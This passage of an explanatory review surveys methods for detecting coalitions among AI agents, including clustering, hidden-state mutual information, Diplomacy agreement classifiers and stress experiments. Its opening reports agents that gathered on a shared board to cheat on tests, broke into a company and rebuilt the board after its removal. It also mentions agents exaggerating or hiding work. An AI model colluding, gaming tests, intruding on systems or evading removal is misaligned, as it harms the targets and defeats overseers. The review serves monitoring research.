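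He also admits that the agents that found the board had mostly already been looking for ways to cheat. The board may have encouraged them to go further, but it also brought together agents inclined to misbehave.

He also worries that copies of a model could all turn to harmful behaviour at once without planning to, for example because they read the same persuasive message or encounter the same feature of a shared system. He therefore recommends monitoring a group of AIs with a different model, ideally from a different family. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study a collective that included copies of it, which illustrates the problem.

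Anderson's most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members. He reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, and that groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the persistent ones. He notes that the agents re-established a board after OpenAI had erased an earlier one on July 6. But the July runs began after the old messages were gone, and PHASEONE10841 seems to have found the method for itself, so a habit of the model may have persisted rather than a group. The goal also remained modest, as Anderson acknowledges, since the agents were trying to pass a test when they broke into a company.

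Developers can't simply train agents never to cooperate. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that collaboration between agents was an industry trend, and that his site hosts spaces where agents coordinate through a shared message board. Anderson argues that each way of training for teamwork has risks. Rewarding agents only for a group's success may make them too deferential. Rewarding each one for its contribution may teach them to exaggerate their work or hide it from other agents. Adding an AI grader to catch such behaviour may only teach them to do it more subtly.

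One partial solution would be to train agents to take orders only from a coordinator that a person has appointed, and to treat everything else they read from other agents as information. The signatures that the agents introduced on July 13 would not have met this standard, because they could show that the same agent had sent two messages but not that anyone had authorized it to give orders.

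## How mergers and splits are detected

Investigators of the July attack could follow agents from one project to another because the agents had posted their plans on a board and OpenAI had kept the transcripts. Observers usually have less evidence, so they must infer which agents belong together from the agents' actions, their writing or the activity inside their models. They must then decide whether a group is the same one they saw earlier.

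### Actions, messages and internal states

Actions are the easiest data to collect, but they show what agents did, not why. Two agents that always request the same server may be allies or just copies of one model. Action data can also miss an alliance, because partners that divide up their work behave differently from each other.

Messages reveal plans and show who replied to whom, but agents may not do what they promise. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023) studied over 10,000 messages between people playing Diplomacy. The text predicted players' negotiation strategies reasonably well but was not enough to predict whether they were trustworthy. A message log also misses anything agents exchange through other channels. For example, the four agents in *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* pass their internal states directly to one another instead of writing text.

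Some audits examine both messages and actions. *Colosseum* (2026) starts from a shared task and a record of the agents' interactions, then measures whether some agents pursued a hidden goal together and how much this harmed the task. It therefore suits teams with an assigned goal better than agents that meet by chance.

Internal representations, or hidden states, are the numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. They might reveal a connection between agents before it affects their behaviour. But two models can also have related hidden states because they have read the same text. Recording hidden states also requires access to the models' internals.

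### Dividing a network into groups

Researchers often turn such data into a network in which each link has a weight, such as the number of messages two agents exchanged. A community is a set of agents with strong links to one another and weak links to everyone else. Here it counts as a cluster, because strong links alone do not show that its members cooperate.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 exchange ten messages per pair, and so do agents 4 and 5. Agent 6 is quieter and exchanges two messages each with 4 and 5. Every pair that crosses between the two trios exchanges one message. The simplest rule would be to cut the network where the fewest messages cross, but that would isolate agent 6, which exchanges only seven messages in all, while nine pass between the trios. A common remedy is to minimise the normalised cut:

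$$\text{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)}+\frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}.$$

Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the two groups, and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of the link weights of every member of $A$. Isolating agent 6 gives $7/7+7/99$, or 1.07. Separating the trios gives the lower value, $9/69+9/37$, or 0.37, so this rule keeps agent 6 with its partners.

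Large populations have too many possible divisions to check one by one, so researchers use spectral methods. They build a matrix from the link weights and calculate one of its eigenvectors, which assigns each agent a number. Agents with strong links to each other tend to get similar numbers, so researchers put those with positive numbers in one group and those with negative numbers in the other. They can then divide each group again.

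The program returns a division even if every link is equally strong, so researchers need to compare the average strength of links within the groups to the average strength of links between them. This ratio is 7.3 for the two trios. A ratio near 1 would mean no real boundary.

Assigning each agent to only one group also works poorly when agents belong to several, as they did on the July message board. *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) describes an algorithm that allows communities to overlap.

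### Matching groups over time

Researchers find mergers and splits by dividing the network into groups at successive times and matching the old groups to the new ones. They often measure the overlap between two groups with the Jaccard index, which is the number of agents in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them.

In a hypothetical example that comes from no published source, the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} become {1,2,3,4,5} and {6}. Their overlaps are:

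| Old group | With {1,2,3,4,5} | With {6} |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0 |
| {4,5,6} | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

If the researcher accepts only matches above 0.5, {1,2,3} has grown, {4,5,6} has vanished and {6} is new. With a threshold of 0.3, the two old groups have merged into the large one and {4,5,6} has also split, even though the agents did the same thing in both cases. {4,5,6} also matches both new groups equally well. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) notes that such ties are common because groups have whole numbers of members, and that a threshold can make the matches clearer but adds another setting to choose.

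The result also depends on how often the researcher observes the groups. Suppose agent 4 moved first, and an extra observation recorded the groups as {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}. From one observation to the next, each group overlaps by at least 0.5 with its own successor and by no more than 0.17 with the other group's successor. Even with a threshold of 0.3, the researcher would find one group growing and the other shrinking, with no merger or split.

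Other rules have different biases. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) counts a merger when a group shares any members with each of several earlier groups in the same linked series. Under that rule, one agent changing sides can produce both a merger and a split. *GED* (2012) distinguishes seven kinds of change, including growth, shrinkage, mergers and splits, but notes that a merger can look like growth when a large group absorbs a small one.

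The example may be most naturally described as a realignment in which agents 4 and 5 changed groups, but all six agents could also have united briefly and then expelled agent 6. With a log of who joined and left, and when, researchers could tell which happened. Without one, they should at least check whether their result holds across a range of thresholds and observation intervals.

### Looking for coalitions in hidden states

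Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, apply spectral division to a network built from hidden states. The weight of each link is the mutual information between two agents' hidden states $X_i$ and $X_j$:

$$I(X_i;X_j)=H(X_i)+H(X_j)-H(X_i,X_j),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. This is zero if the states are independent and rises as knowing one reveals more about the other.

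The main test used twelve small neural networks in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. All members of a group saw the same target, and the members of each pair shared a second one. Agents received higher rewards when they chose the same action as the rest of their group and their partner. The method cleanly separated one group from the other two in four of five runs, and it recovered all six pairs in every run. In another test, two agents swapped groups during training. Rewards dipped and then recovered, leaving no lasting sign of the swap, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

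Berg and colleagues also tested whether the method would falsely detect coalitions among agents that only behaved alike. They separately trained twelve agents to imitate three fixed rules, with four agents per rule. Agents with the same rule made the same choice 98.4% of the time, and clustering them by behaviour recovered the three groups exactly. The researchers then gave every agent its own random input and compared hidden states. Links within the groups found by the method were only 1% stronger than links between them, and none of the three rule groups stood out. When the agents received shared inputs instead, the three rule groups reappeared.

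Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the method detects real coupling, but shared inputs could also explain their positive results. The networks in the main test had no memory, and the paper describes no messages between them. While its weights stay constant, such a network's hidden state depends only on its current input. Two agents' hidden states could therefore be related only through the targets they both saw. If their inputs had been independent, the groups would have disappeared in the main test too, however well the agents had learned to work together. The swap has the same problem, because an agent that changed groups would also have started seeing its new group's target.

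One easy check would be to apply the method to the same networks before training. If it found the same groups then, it would be detecting shared inputs rather than learned cooperation. A stronger test would give each agent a private input, let the agents exchange messages, and then alter one agent's hidden state to see whether its partners' states changed. The researchers acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from common input, and they recommend using the method to flag groups for closer study.

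Their language-model test is further removed from real groups of agents, because the "agents" were only four names in descriptions read by one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model's hidden states at those names reflected the two described teams in all five runs. When the text put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice working with Carol, the hidden states grouped the names by team label. When the text gave no labels, they grouped them by who worked together. A monitor could therefore find an apparent coalition simply because a prompt had assigned agents to teams.

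The method needs hidden states from every agent. A developer can record these for its own models, but outside investigators usually cannot, and no single company would have all the records if agents from several developers interacted.

Comparing agents in pairs can also miss a coalition of three. Suppose A and B each choose red or blue by tossing a coin, and C chooses red if they match and blue if they don't. Any two of these agents look independent, yet their choices together determine the third agent's. Riedl and Rosas call this kind of dependence synergy. They note that a full analysis becomes impractical with six or more variables, so researchers often study small subsets. Riedl studied trios in his number-guessing game. When prompts told agents to think about what others might do, a trio's guesses predicted the group's next error about as well as its best pair's guesses did, so pairs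 were enough in that case.

### Finding agreements in Diplomacy messages

Diplomacy players often discuss their alliances in writing. In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to identify the places that two players mentioned in private messages. They then used a model from Meta's Cicero to predict each unit's next order before and after the conversation, and a classifier to infer from the change whether the players had reached an agreement about that unit.

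The researchers labelled five games by hand to train and test the classifier. In the test portion, 63% of the agreements it flagged were real, and it found 48% of the real ones. GPT-4o by itself found a similar share of the real agreements, but only 26% of those it flagged were real. The task is hard partly because agreements are rare, occurring in only 444 of the 16,962 labelled cases.

They then applied the classifier to the rest of their 140 games. It found 11,008 agreements, and players carried out 8,344 (76%). This rate may overstate how trustworthy the players were. If the classifier mistook an order that a player already intended to give for an agreement, the player would appear to have kept a promise.

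Kulkarni and colleagues tried to predict which agreements would last by estimating how much each player would gain and how confident each would be that the other would comply. They multiplied these estimates and used the result to rank the agreement against alternative orders for the same units. Agreements that players kept ranked first 74% of the time, compared with 26% for those they broke. A ranking based only on expected gains barely distinguished kept agreements from broken ones.

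The result is a network of agreements rather than a set of separate groups, because a player can make deals with several rivals at once. This suits Diplomacy, but detecting mergers or splits would still require dividing the network into groups each turn and matching those groups over time. The method also assumes that players make all their agreements in these messages, and the researchers tested it only on people. AI agents that negotiate in a different style or use another channel could be harder to follow.

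### Coordination in a simulated social network

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured coordination from public activity in a simulated social network of fifty agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Some agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, while the others played ordinary users. In the first of three conditions, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also discussed strategy privately every five rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

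| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Strategy discussions | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Clustering | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of re-shared posts | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist, clustering measures how often an agent's contacts are linked to one another, and reciprocity measures how often links run both ways. A single run with 500 agents showed the same general pattern, although its networks were much sparser.

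Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply telling agents who their teammates are can produce almost as much coordination as letting them discuss strategy. But the prompt that named the teammates also included the instructions that agents "must actively coordinate" and that coordination was "not optional". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being ordered to work with them. Separating them would require a condition that gave agents the names without the order.

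Ordinary users are also a weak baseline, because they had different political views and no campaign to promote. Agents that all want to spread one hashtag will tend to share the same posts even if they ignore who wrote them. The goal-only condition is a better comparison, but its agents could see one another's posts and may have adjusted to them. The study also cannot show how groups change, because the researchers assigned the agents to the campaign and combined each run's interactions into one network.

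### Testing whether stress was the cause

Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting collective behaviour from identifying its cause. To show that a shortage led agents to form an alliance, a researcher needs a baseline of agents that face the same shortage but cannot influence one another. The agents in the main experiment must also be free to choose their groups, unlike Johnson's "tribes", which followed a programmed rule.

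Riedl's baseline, which shifts each agent's record in time, would be misleading here. If a shortage hits every agent in round 50, shifting the records removes their shared reaction to it as well as any coordination, so the shared reaction could be mistaken for an alliance. A better method is to build artificial groups by taking one agent from each of several runs with the same schedule of stress. These agents experienced the same shortage but never met. If the artificial groups appear to merge as often as the real ones, the researcher has no evidence of coordination.

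Stress can also distort the measurement. If an operator cuts each agent's message allowance by 80%, a network built from messages will look fragmented even if every alliance survives. Researchers should then check something the cut did not affect, such as whether agents still share computing time with their partners and refuse it to others.

Repeated runs are necessary because groups can merge or split by chance. If mergers occur in six of ten runs with stress and three of ten without it, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance nearly one time in five. If they occur in 30 of 50 and 15 of 50, such a difference would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents or messages. Orlando and colleagues report that the similarity of campaign posts rose significantly from 0.86 to 0.87 when they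 named the teammates, but they treated each pair of posts as separate evidence. With only ten runs per condition, such a small difference is unconvincing.

Finally, researchers should raise the stress in steps and then lower it, holding each level long enough for agents to respond. Groups that merge as a threat grows and separate as it fades are better evidence of a response to stress than a single merger after a single shock. Groups that stay together after the threat fades may be lagging behind it, as the landscape model predicts, or their members may have had more time to get to know one another. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers should include control runs at a constant threat and runs that start with a high threat, lower it and then raise it again. They should also choose the matching threshold before seeing the results, because changing it from 0.5 to 0.3 afterwards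 could produce a merger that the original threshold didn't detect.
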